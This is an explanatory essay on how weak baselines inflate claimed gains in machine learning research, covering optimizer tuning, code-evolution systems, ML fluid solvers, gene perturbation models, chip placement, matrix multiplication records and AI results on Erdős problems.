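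Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that badly scaled settings can make an optimizer's speedup shrink as models grow. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model gets wider. With those rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1 times.

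Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates that loss is proportional to compute raised to a power of about −0.05. At that rate, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute (2% divided by 0.05), so an optimizer with slightly wrong settings can easily lose an apparent 1.4-fold speedup.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), by most of the team behind the original comparison, found that standard Muon still gained only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. A version called Hyperball, which holds the size of each parameter matrix and each update constant, gained 20–30%. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, attribute the difference mainly to step size. They reproduced part of Hyperball's behaviour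 with the standard version by changing only its learning rate during training. If they are right, some of Hyperball's gain comes from a better learning-rate schedule, which a well-tuned baseline could also have had.

Results on larger models are more encouraging for the new optimizers. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) tested their own optimizer on models with up to 8 billion active parameters, after tuning AdamW at the sizes they tested where feasible. ARO was 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW and 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast as Muon, which implies that Muon was nearly 1.2 times as fast as AdamW. This counts against the prediction that Wen and colleagues extrapolated from their smaller runs, that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Still, all of these gains are well below the two- and threefold speedups in some earlier papers.

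Equal tuning takes substantial resources to do properly. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should cover. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a track of AlgoPerf, a competition for training methods, that avoids this problem. Each entry must use one fixed set of settings for nine different tasks, so nobody can tune it to any one of them. However, this tests how well a method works without tuning for each task, and a method that is excellent after tuning may do badly without it.

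### Code evolution

In code evolution, a language model writes programs, a tester scores them, and the model modifies and combines earlier ones to produce better versions. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Sakana AI's open-source ShinkaEvolve both work this way. Such systems have many parts, including rules for choosing which programs to build on and for dividing the work between several language models. Developers often compare one elaborate system with another, so it is hard to tell whether the extra parts help.

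*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Random sampling asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for a batch, shows the model some of the programs that ran successfully, chosen at random rather than by quality, then asks for another batch, and repeats this for a few rounds.

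The main test used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. In one, the program has to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each method could spend $20 per problem on calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and all three received the same prompts, with little mathematical advice. Gideoni and colleagues also tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings to improve its results.

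Random sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on 2 of the 9 problems, tied on 2 and lost on 5. Sequential sampling won on 4, tied on 2 and lost on 3. This second result is too close to show that sequential sampling is better, especially as ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, but it gives no sign that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery helped. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can test many programs at once.

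In this comparison, the simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve split its budget between Pro and two cheaper models. That split is part of ShinkaEvolve's design, so it is fair to judge the system by it, but a version that used only Pro might have done better.

Prompts can also make one search method look better than another. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its previously published result in 3 of 3 runs with these hints and in 1 of 3 without them. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the hints had no effect and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with hints would still succeed one time in five. Requiring the same prompt for every method is still reasonable, since it takes almost no effort.

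Reformulating a problem had a much larger effect than changing the search method. In the uncertainty inequality problem, the aim is to find as low a bound as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods matched it. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and these three methods all reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The new formulation, which people designed, improved the bound roughly twenty times as much as search alone had.

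Other tasks gave similar results. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions, in 6 of 10 such competitions, although random sampling beat it in only 2. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 difficult scheduling and routing-type optimization problems. In another test, automated searches designed scaffolds for a mathematics exam. A scaffold is a series of language-model calls that together answer a question. Every scaffold the searches initially selected did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used.

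Those scaffolds had scored more than 10 points higher during the search. Part of the drop has the same cause as in the 19-tries example, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Given the noise that Gideoni and colleagues report, a scaffold's score after three passes through the exam would typically be off by about 2 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 points better than it was. The new exam also seems to have been harder, since the majority vote's score fell by about 5 points.

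The simple methods also use a language model, so the comparison tests what the search system adds to the model, not whether language models are good at mathematics. If anything, the simple methods' success suggests that most of the performance came from the model. AlphaEvolve's discoveries are still valid, because a better bound is an improvement however it was found. $20 of simple sampling also did not reproduce all of them. On a problem about arranging spheres in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 and both simple methods reached 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so that difference can't be credited to its search method.

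### AI agents and classical tuning methods

To measure what the language model itself contributes, researchers need a baseline without one. Tuning is a convenient test because programs that search for good settings existed long before language models. The simplest, random search, tries settings at random. Others, such as TPE, use the results so far to choose what to try next.

Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, examined the claim that language models find good settings in very few tries. On eight datasets, their AI advisor started at 88.7% accuracy, while random search averaged 83.7% on its first try. But the advisor first tested a fixed default that the researchers had supplied and random search did not have. The program consulted the language model only after that test, so the advisor's initial lead came from the default.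 When random search started from the same default, the advisor led by 0.20 points after two tries, had no lead after five, and was 0.37 points behind after twelve.

The scoring rule can have a similar effect. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents and classical methods five attempts to improve each of 30 machine learning programs. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting settings, and 1 means reaching the published result. The main ranking counts only the fifth attempt, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 0.407, GPT-5.5 0.305 and random search −0.034. But random search's fifth attempt is no more likely to be its best than any other, and anyone using the method would keep the best settings found. An agent can see its earlier results and return to settings that worked. Counting only the last attempt therefore probably understates random search more than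 it does the agents, so some of the agents' lead may come from the scoring rule.

An agent that can rewrite code has more options than one that only chooses settings. In *autoresearch*, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the training code of a small language model to improve its predictions. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave several agents and classical methods 24 hours each on this task. The starting code had an error of about 0.991. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced it to 0.9770 by editing the code, and TPE, a classical method, reduced it to 0.9768 by adjusting 14 settings within ranges that the researchers had chosen. The difference is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The agent improved substantively on the starting code, but no more than TPE, which is much older and cheaper.

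The best result, 0.9739, came from a combination in which Claude Opus 4.6 made about 30% of the proposals and a classical method made the rest, so the model contributed something that classical search lacked. The study covers only one task, with three runs per method. It dates from March 2026, so newer models may do better on their own.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) found that tuning explained only a small part of an AI agent's gains. The study started Claude Opus 4.6 from published methods on 20 scientific benchmarks, and the original researchers had already tuned 10 of those methods. To measure the effect of tuning, the study also ran the same agent with the same 12 hours and eight GPUs, but allowed it only to search for better settings with random search and TPE. The restricted agent achieved a small fraction of the full agent's gain and stayed well behind on every benchmark. Most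 of the improvement must therefore have come from changes that tuning could not make, such as a different model design or training objective.

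## Outdated solvers and simple heuristics as the baseline: scientific discovery

Tuning can't fix a baseline that uses the wrong method. Researchers who compare an AI model with older techniques need to know which one is best for the problem, but often only people in another discipline know. The best-documented case is fluid simulation.

### Machine learning for fluid equations

Engineers simulate air, water and plasma by solving partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity such as velocity changes over time to how it varies in space. A standard solver divides space into a grid and time into short steps, then calculates each step from the one before. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks on the output of these solvers, hoping to get a good enough answer much faster.

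Nick McGreivy moved into this field in 2018 as a doctoral student in plasma physics at Princeton. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, published in Understanding AI, he recalls that when he tried to build on impressive published results, the methods performed much worse than advertised. He and Ammar Hakim then searched the literature for papers that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed or cost with a standard solver's. They checked the publication lists of researchers they knew of, then every paper that cited either of two influential papers. By April 2023 they had 358 candidates, of which 82 qualified. Of the qualifying papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver and only 4 reported doing worse.

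McGreivy and Hakim checked the main claim of each of the 76 papers against two rules. The first required a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time. Authors typically broke it by timing the solver that had produced their training data, which ran on a much finer grid than it needed to match the network's accuracy. The second required an efficient numerical method for the equation. One paper used a two-dimensional code on a one-dimensional problem, and three cited a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results or appendix.

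Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 seemed to use a strong baseline, and 2 were doubtful. The 14 tended to report smaller gains. The second rule requires some judgement because there is no official list of efficient methods, so McGreivy and Hakim emailed every paper's authors. They received 15 replies about 23 papers. Six replies disagreed with the assessment, and McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries as a result. When they were unsure whether a paper had broken a rule, they counted the rule as followed.

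McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. One came from the paper that introduced DeepONet, a type of neural network, and used the advection equation, which describes something carried along by a flow, like dye in a pipe. The original baseline stored the solution at 100 grid points and took 0.009 seconds, and the network was 24 times faster. They replaced this baseline with a discontinuous Galerkin method, which fits a curve inside each grid cell and so needs far fewer cells when the solution is smooth. With 13 cells, it reached similar accuracy in 0.00006 seconds on a laptop. The new baseline was therefore 150 times faster than the original (0.009 / 0.00006), which makes the network about six times slower than the better solver (150 / 24). Their summary table gives ten times slower, presumably a rounded figure. The computers and starting conditions were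 not identical, but these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 150.

Stronger baselines beat the network in seven of the ten reruns, and the network kept a smaller lead in the other three. The claimed speedup for the Fourier neural operator, one of the most cited methods in the field, fell from as much as 1,000 times to 7 times, and even that figure came from comparing a network on a GPU with a solver on a laptop processor. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where classical methods are especially good, so the seven-in-ten rate may not hold for complicated three-dimensional flows.

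### How a better solver removed an 80-fold speedup

One of the ten papers followed the first rule but still had a weak baseline. A Google team led by Dmitrii Kochkov trained a network to correct the errors of a solver running on a coarse grid. At equal accuracy, the combination was 40 to 80 times faster than the solver alone. That solver used a finite-volume method, which tracks what flows in and out of each cell. But the test flow was smooth and repeated at its edges, and spectral methods, which represent the solution as a sum of waves, are much more efficient for such flows. McGreivy and Hakim found that a spectral solver on a GPU was over 80 times faster than the finite-volume solver, which made it slightly faster than the network-corrected solver.

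Dresdner, Kochkov and other Google researchers had already reached a similar conclusion in *Learning to correct spectral methods for simulating turbulent flows* (2022), which added a learned correction to a spectral solver. In two dimensions, the computation a simulation needs grows with the cube of the number of grid points per side, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Compared with the finite-volume method, the network had allowed a grid 8 to 10 times coarser, which reduces computation by a factor of at least 8³ = 512 before counting the network itself. With the spectral solver, it allowed a grid only about twice as coarse, so it could reduce computation by a factor of at most about 2³ = 8. The network took about ten times as long to run as the solver's own step, which cancelled the saving.

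Even the harder version of this test may be too easy. Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026), in *Generative AI in Turbulence*, point out that this kind of two-dimensional flow is among the smoothest that researchers use and lacks the sudden, extreme fluctuations of real three-dimensional turbulence. A weak result on this flow doesn't rule out gains on rougher flows, where spectral methods lose some of their advantage. Dresdner and colleagues suggest the same.

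### Speedups that survived, and the cost of training

Networks have since done better against solvers chosen for the problem. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) compared a modified Fourier neural operator with a suitable classical solver on three tasks. On two-dimensional fluid flow, the operator was roughly ten times faster than a spectral solver at errors of around 1%, with both running on the same kind of processor. This is consistent with the Google result because the Google network corrected every short time step, while Huang and Stuart's replaced many short steps with one long one.

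On the second task, water seeping through porous rock, the network was only slightly faster than the classical solver when both ran on a CPU. Moving the network to a GPU made it another ten times faster, but the solver ran on a single CPU core, so most of the speedup came from the hardware. On the third task, air pressure on the surface of a car, the network predicted the pressure directly, while the solver had to calculate the flow through the whole space around the car.

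The networks lost on all three tasks when the required accuracy was high. On the porous-rock problem, eight times as much training data reduced the error only from 0.92% to 0.49%, whereas the classical solver could keep improving by using a finer grid.

Huang and Stuart left out the cost of training, which is reasonable only for a network that will answer a very large number of queries. McGreivy and Hakim give a formula for how many it needs. Let C be the total time spent generating data and training, t the baseline's time per query, and s the network's speedup. The network breaks even after N queries, where

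C + N × t / s = N × t, so N = C / [t × (1 − 1/s)]

Once s is large, raising it further has almost no direct effect on N. A speedup of 10 makes the term in round brackets 0.9, and a speedup of 1,000 makes it 0.999. The time spent on training, including generating the data, matters much more. If the network learns from 1,000 solutions that each took the baseline's time or longer, it cannot break even before its 1,000th query, however fast it is.

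Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, measured the break-even point on a similar porous-rock problem. With 1,000 training samples, it was about 30,000 queries on a 64 × 64 grid and 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. They also recalculated the speedup for the showcase application in the original Fourier neural operator paper. It fell from 440-fold per query to about 1.5-fold once they included the time spent preparing the network.

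### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

Biologists can switch a chosen gene on or off in a cell, which they call a perturbation, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs. A model that could predict the results of untested perturbations would therefore save a lot of laboratory work. Several deep learning models are meant to do this, including GEARS, which uses known relationships between genes, and scGPT and scFoundation, which their developers first trained on data from millions of cells. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with an older neural network called CPA, with a method based on an inferred gene network, and with the prediction that gene activity does not change.

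Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models against simpler rules. The first test used an experiment that had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple rule just adds the two separate effects:

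predicted activity for A and B together = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

All seven models had substantially larger errors than this additive rule, which uses no data on pairs at all.

The additive rule can't predict interactions, where two genes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Finding interactions would be the main reason to use a more complex model, but none of the seven models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline has some predictive value because most interactions in the data had a joint effect smaller than the sum, and a prediction of no change is always smaller than the sum.

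In a second test, the models predicted the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. None consistently beat a linear model or even the average response to all the training perturbations. A linear model also trained on perturbations in a different cell line did best throughout, which suggests that relevant data mattered more than model complexity.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think some of the original comparisons were too easy. CPA was never meant to predict unseen perturbations, and the linear model in scGPT's tests seems to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any gene it hadn't seen. They also asked the models' developers to check their code, and a correction from CPA's developers made CPA's results worse. The study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) found in *Systema* that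 simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

### The reply about metrics

Defenders of the deep learning models answered that the scoring was at fault. Suppose a perturbation changes 10 of 1,000 genes by 2 units each and leaves the rest unchanged. A prediction of no change has a total squared error of 10 × 2² = 40. A model that gets all ten genes exactly right, but is off by 0.25 on each of the other 990, has an error of 990 × 0.25² ≈ 62. The model gets a worse score even though its prediction is much more useful to a biologist.

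*Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes giving more weight to the genes that respond, and checking every metric to confirm that a repeat of the same experiment scores well and the average of all perturbations scores badly. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied similar checks to 13 metrics on 14 datasets. On the metrics that passed, deep learning beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model, and it sometimes beat the additive rule.

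Two of the critics, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), discussed these proposals in a talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*. They accepted that ordinary metrics have weaknesses, but noted that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out the genes that should have stayed the same, so a model that predicts large changes everywhere could escape a penalty. Weighting the genes instead of dropping some reduces this problem. The critics' own study had also tried several sets of genes, including the most affected ones, and the additive rule performed best on gene pairs each time.

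Averages over all perturbations may hide where deep learning helps. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, scored each perturbation separately on nine datasets. Simple rules nearly solved about 40% of the perturbations and did poorly on about 30%. On those 30%, deep learning was better at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not at predicting how much they respond.

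Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, show how much the comparison with a simple baseline depends on the metric. For drugs the models hadn't seen, two of the models predicted the direction of change correctly about 81% of the time, but their predicted changes were less than a third of the real size. A simple linear model got the overall size about right, but its direction was right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets and found that none worked consistently on new cell types. The newer predictors in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) still scored in the same range as simple ones.

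The metrics argument is a convincing objection to total squared error, but it supports only part of the original claim. Beating a baseline that always predicts the average shows little, because that baseline uses no knowledge of the gene in question. A laboratory deciding whether to use a deep learning model needs to know whether it beats the additive rule and the linear model, and the evidence on that is mixed.

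### Chip layout

Chip designers have to place large blocks called macros, such as memory units, so that the wires between components are short and not too crowded. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a Google team trained an AI system, later named AlphaChip, to place macros one at a time. The baselines were simulated annealing, an academic program called RePlAce, and layouts by human designers. A version of this work appeared in *Nature* in 2021.

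Simulated annealing makes random changes to a starting layout. It keeps every change that helps and, early on, some that don't, so that it can escape poor layouts. Google gave the annealing program the same inputs and cost function as the AI, but RePlAce had a different objective. The human designers belonged to a production team that spent several weeks improving their layouts with feedback from commercial software, so they were not an obviously weak baseline. But outsiders can't repeat that comparison without access to Google's chip designs.

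Critics tested the code that Google had released and argued that good annealing did better. Google's team replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chip blocks before the test. In the *Nature* paper, it had practised on 20 blocks. The team compared the omission to judging the Go program AlphaGo without letting it play any games first. The objection is fair because the critics tested the system without experience it was designed to learn from.

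After Google released a pre-trained model in August 2024, the critics repeated the work with it. The revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) also used a stronger annealer, which ran several searches in parallel and used a 1994 technique called "go with the winners" to drop the worst searches and continue from copies of the best. This annealer beat AlphaChip on the cost function and on measures of the finished chip, with far less computing. It also won on a design with 532 macros, which matters because Google's team had cited production use on blocks with more than 500.

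The annealing in the 2020 paper therefore looks like a weak baseline, since the improvement was decades old and would have taken little to include. The dispute over human designers is harder to settle. AlphaChip's use in Google's products is evidence that Google's engineers found it worth using, but it doesn't show how good the layouts would have been with the best alternative. The 2020 comparison also didn't include a commercial program that places the macros itself. It used commercial software only to give feedback to the human designers and to finish layouts that AlphaChip and RePlAce had begun.

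### Graph problems and bin packing

A similar dispute concerns the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest group of points in a network with no links between them. In 2022, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber reported that a graph neural network matched or beat existing solvers on this and related problems, and could handle millions of variables. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi replied that a simple greedy algorithm did better. The algorithm repeatedly picks a point with the fewest remaining links and deletes that point's neighbours. On problems with a million variables, it found larger groups than the graph neural network and ran about 10,000 times faster.

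Schuetz and colleagues replied that their critics had picked a problem where greedy methods are known to work well, while their network was a general-purpose tool. They also published better results from an improved version. This is a reasonable defence of the general claim, but Schuetz and colleagues had chosen this problem to showcase their network, and the greedy algorithm takes only a few lines of code.

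Bin packing is the task of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a code-evolution system from 2023, wrote rules for the version where items arrive one at a time. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest container that still has room. On one set of tests with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more containers than the theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more than the minimum.

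That leaves almost no room for improvement, so no baseline could have beaten it by much on those tests. However, FunSearch had developed its rule on items with the same distribution of sizes, which best fit ignores. In the 1990s, computer scientists had published packing rules that adapt to item sizes, and these would have been a closer match. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) later tested rules written by language models on a much wider range of packing problems, and most did not generalise as well as simple rules. A specialised rule is still valuable to a company whose items always follow the same pattern, but the company should compare it with other specialised rules.

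### Weather forecasting as a contrasting case

AI weather models were tested against a strong baseline from the start. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a physics model that meteorologists widely regarded as the best in the world. Dresdner and colleagues mention that its core is a spectral method, the same technique that had eliminated the Google team's speedup on fluids. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the centre's main single forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. The developers scored the physics model against the centre's own record of the weather, so that starting from slightly different data wouldn't lower its score.

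The AI also had more room to improve on the baseline in weather forecasting. A network that learns from a fluid solver's output can be faster than the solver but generally can't be more accurate. Physics-based weather models have to approximate clouds and other processes that are too small for their grids, so their forecasts contain systematic errors. GraphCast learned from decades of reconstructed past weather, based partly on real observations, so it could learn to avoid some of those errors. The time saved on forecasts also makes up for the computing time used in training more easily, because weather services run new forecasts several times a day.

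The scoring method still matters in weather forecasting. Biferale and Buzzicotti think the claims for AI forecasts are well founded for global and medium-scale weather, but less so for extreme events and rare local ones. As with predictions about genes, mean squared error favours caution, so a forecast that smooths out a storm may score better than one that puts it slightly in the wrong place.

### Why some fields use weak baselines more often

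Weather services publish forecasts every day and score them by agreed methods, so the developer of an AI model has little freedom to choose a weak baseline. Fluid dynamics researchers usually choose their own equation, grid and solver. McGreivy and Hakim note that experts in numerical methods tend to study the theory of their algorithms more than they run benchmarks, which leaves outsiders without a ranking. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, lists the lack of a common standard and of hidden test data among the problems of scientific machine learning in general. Existing benchmarks can also give conflicting results. Huang, Wang and colleagues found that the Fourier neural operator beat a rival network on every task in one published collection, 43% in a second and 20% in a third.

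Authors and reviewers also tend to come from the same discipline. According to Biferale and Buzzicotti, many papers on machine learning for fluids are by researchers from outside the field, who may not know which numerical method is most efficient. A reviewer at a machine learning conference can judge the design of a network but may have no reason to suspect that a finite-volume solver is the wrong choice for a smooth flow. Machine learning venues make this worse by rewarding new ideas and positive results. McGreivy and Hakim found that 80% of the 76 papers claiming a speedup mentioned speed or computing requirements in the abstract. They also examined 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers know to be slower than standard solvers for this task, and only 8% mentioned either in the abstract.

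Strong baselines can also be hard to use. A general-purpose simulation package is easy to install, but it is slower because it handles many kinds of problem, while the network it is compared with handles only one. Writing a specialised solver takes expertise. In chip design, the strongest programs are commercial products, and their licences have often restricted the publication of benchmark results. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, since the developers of the cell models could easily have tried adding two gene effects together.

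McGreivy and Hakim recommend that funders pay specialists to set challenge problems for machine learning researchers. They take as their example CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organisers choose the proteins and the scoring method, and predictions are scored against the laboratory measurements, so the teams don't need to choose a baseline.

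## The best known result as the baseline: mathematics, algorithms and speed records

Mathematicians and algorithm designers can use the best published result as a baseline, which nobody needs to tune. This baseline can still be weak, because the researchers making the comparison may have missed a better result in the literature, or the record may have lasted only because few people tried to beat it.

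### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The schoolbook way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method first to the grid and then to the blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its code-evolution system AlphaEvolve had multiplied 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and described Strassen's algorithm as the best previously known "in this setting".

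Several earlier schemes needed 48 multiplications or fewer, each under some condition. The table combines the history in the forum post *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* with the one in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025), which also presents its own scheme.

| Scheme | Year | Multiplications | Arithmetic it needs | Works on blocks |
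|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 1968 | 48 | any in which xy = yx | no |
| Strassen | 1969 | 49 | any | yes |
| Waksman | 1970 | 46 | xy = yx, and division by 2 | no |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | 47 | only where 1 + 1 = 0 | yes |
| Kaporin | 2024 | 48 | complex numbers | yes |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | complex numbers | yes |
| Dumas and colleagues | 2025 | 48 | any with division by 2 | yes |

Winograd's scheme shows why the last column matters. It uses the identity

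x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₂y₁

Each of the last two products involves only a row of the first matrix or only a column of the second, so a program can compute it once and reuse it. That leaves 2 products for each of the 16 entries, plus 2 for each of the four rows and four columns, or 48 in all. But multiplying out the brackets gives y₂x₂ where the left-hand side has x₂y₂, and these are equal for ordinary and complex numbers but not always for matrices.

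This rules out the main use of small schemes, which is multiplying large matrices. A program divides a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, applies the scheme to the blocks, and repeats this inside each block, so the entries the scheme multiplies are themselves matrices. The work for n × n matrices grows as n^2.807 with 49 multiplications per level and as n^2.792 with 48. Strassen's 49 was therefore a reasonable baseline for large matrices. For a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, the record had been 46 multiplications since 1970, so AlphaEvolve's 48 was worse.

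Some tricks beyond the standard kind of scheme do work on blocks. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) builds them by swapping matrix rows and columns, but its formulas give at least 58 multiplications at this size. AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed only 47, but in an arithmetic that can't be used for ordinary numbers.

Kaporin's result is a more serious problem for the announcement. Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that Igor Kaporin published a similar result in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme over the complex numbers. If Kaporin was first, the strong baseline was already 48 multiplications and AlphaEvolve only tied the record.

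AlphaEvolve's scheme still proved more useful than Kaporin's. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so a scheme that relies on complex numbers offers little to anyone whose data are real. Dumas and colleagues rewrote AlphaEvolve's scheme using only fractions, which reduced the record for real numbers from 49 multiplications to 48. They cite later work reporting that Kaporin's scheme is different and cannot be rewritten this way.

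The practical gain is tiny once additions are counted as well as multiplications. Dumas and colleagues' most efficient version of the new scheme takes about 7 × n^2.792 operations in total, compared with about 5 × n^2.807 for the most efficient version of Strassen's method. The new scheme needs fewer operations only when n^0.015 exceeds 7/5, which happens when the matrices have several billion rows.

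Other papers have repeated the result without its conditions. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits AlphaEvolve with the version for real numbers as well, and *ResearchEVO* (2026) calls AlphaEvolve's scheme the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years. Theorists had beaten Strassen's exponent by 1978 and lowered it to about 2.55 by 1981, although their methods save time only on enormous matrices.

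### Wu's method and AlphaGeometry

Even when researchers compare a new system with the best older method, they may underestimate how well that method performs. In January 2024 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a program for geometric deduction. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best earlier method in the comparison, Wu's method, solved 10. Wu's method dates from the 1970s and works by turning a geometric diagram into polynomial equations and checking the theorem by algebra.

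A few months later, Sinha and colleagues reran Wu's method and it solved 15 problems. Combined with programs for geometric deduction, it solved 21 on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. This reduces AlphaGeometry's lead from 15 problems to 4. But part of the deduction software came from the AlphaGeometry project, so the result for Wu's method alone is a fairer estimate of what was available beforehand, and AlphaGeometry leads that by 10 problems. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so together they solved 27.

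### Erdős problems with solutions already in print

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a misrepresentation, because "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained one. Weil deleted the post.

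Finding those papers was useful, but it showed skill at searching the literature, not at proving theorems. The missing check would have taken little effort, since the same model could have run it before anyone claimed a new proof. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve to look for bounds on a counting problem, handles the comparison with earlier work better. It reports that a 2024 paper has better bounds for one family of cases than AlphaEvolve found, and that AlphaEvolve ran with very little computing power.

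Later results on Erdős problems are much harder to dismiss. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) had described answers to these problems as AI's greatest successes in mathematics. One came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the problem had been open for 80 years and mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true. Specialists would almost certainly have known of any earlier published disproof.

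Specialists can also recognise their own methods in an AI's proof. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments on several hundred results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Roman Sauer found his own technique in two of the proofs, which were on very different problems, and described both solutions as deeply creative. The ingredients were in the literature, but he gave no sign of having seen the results before.

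### How contested a record was

Extra attempts help against a record just as extra tuning helps one of two identical methods look better. If n people have each made one attempt at a problem and a newcomer of equal ability makes k, the newcomer breaks the record with probability

k / (n + k)

A single attempt therefore beats one earlier attempt half the time, but beats the best of 99 only 1% of the time. An AI system that makes 900 attempts would beat the best of 100 human attempts 90% of the time, even if its typical attempt is no better than a person's. Real attempts differ in quality and build on each other, so the formula is only a guide. But it shows that a record is harder to beat when people have made more serious attempts at it, and that an AI's success is weaker evidence of capability when it needed more attempts.

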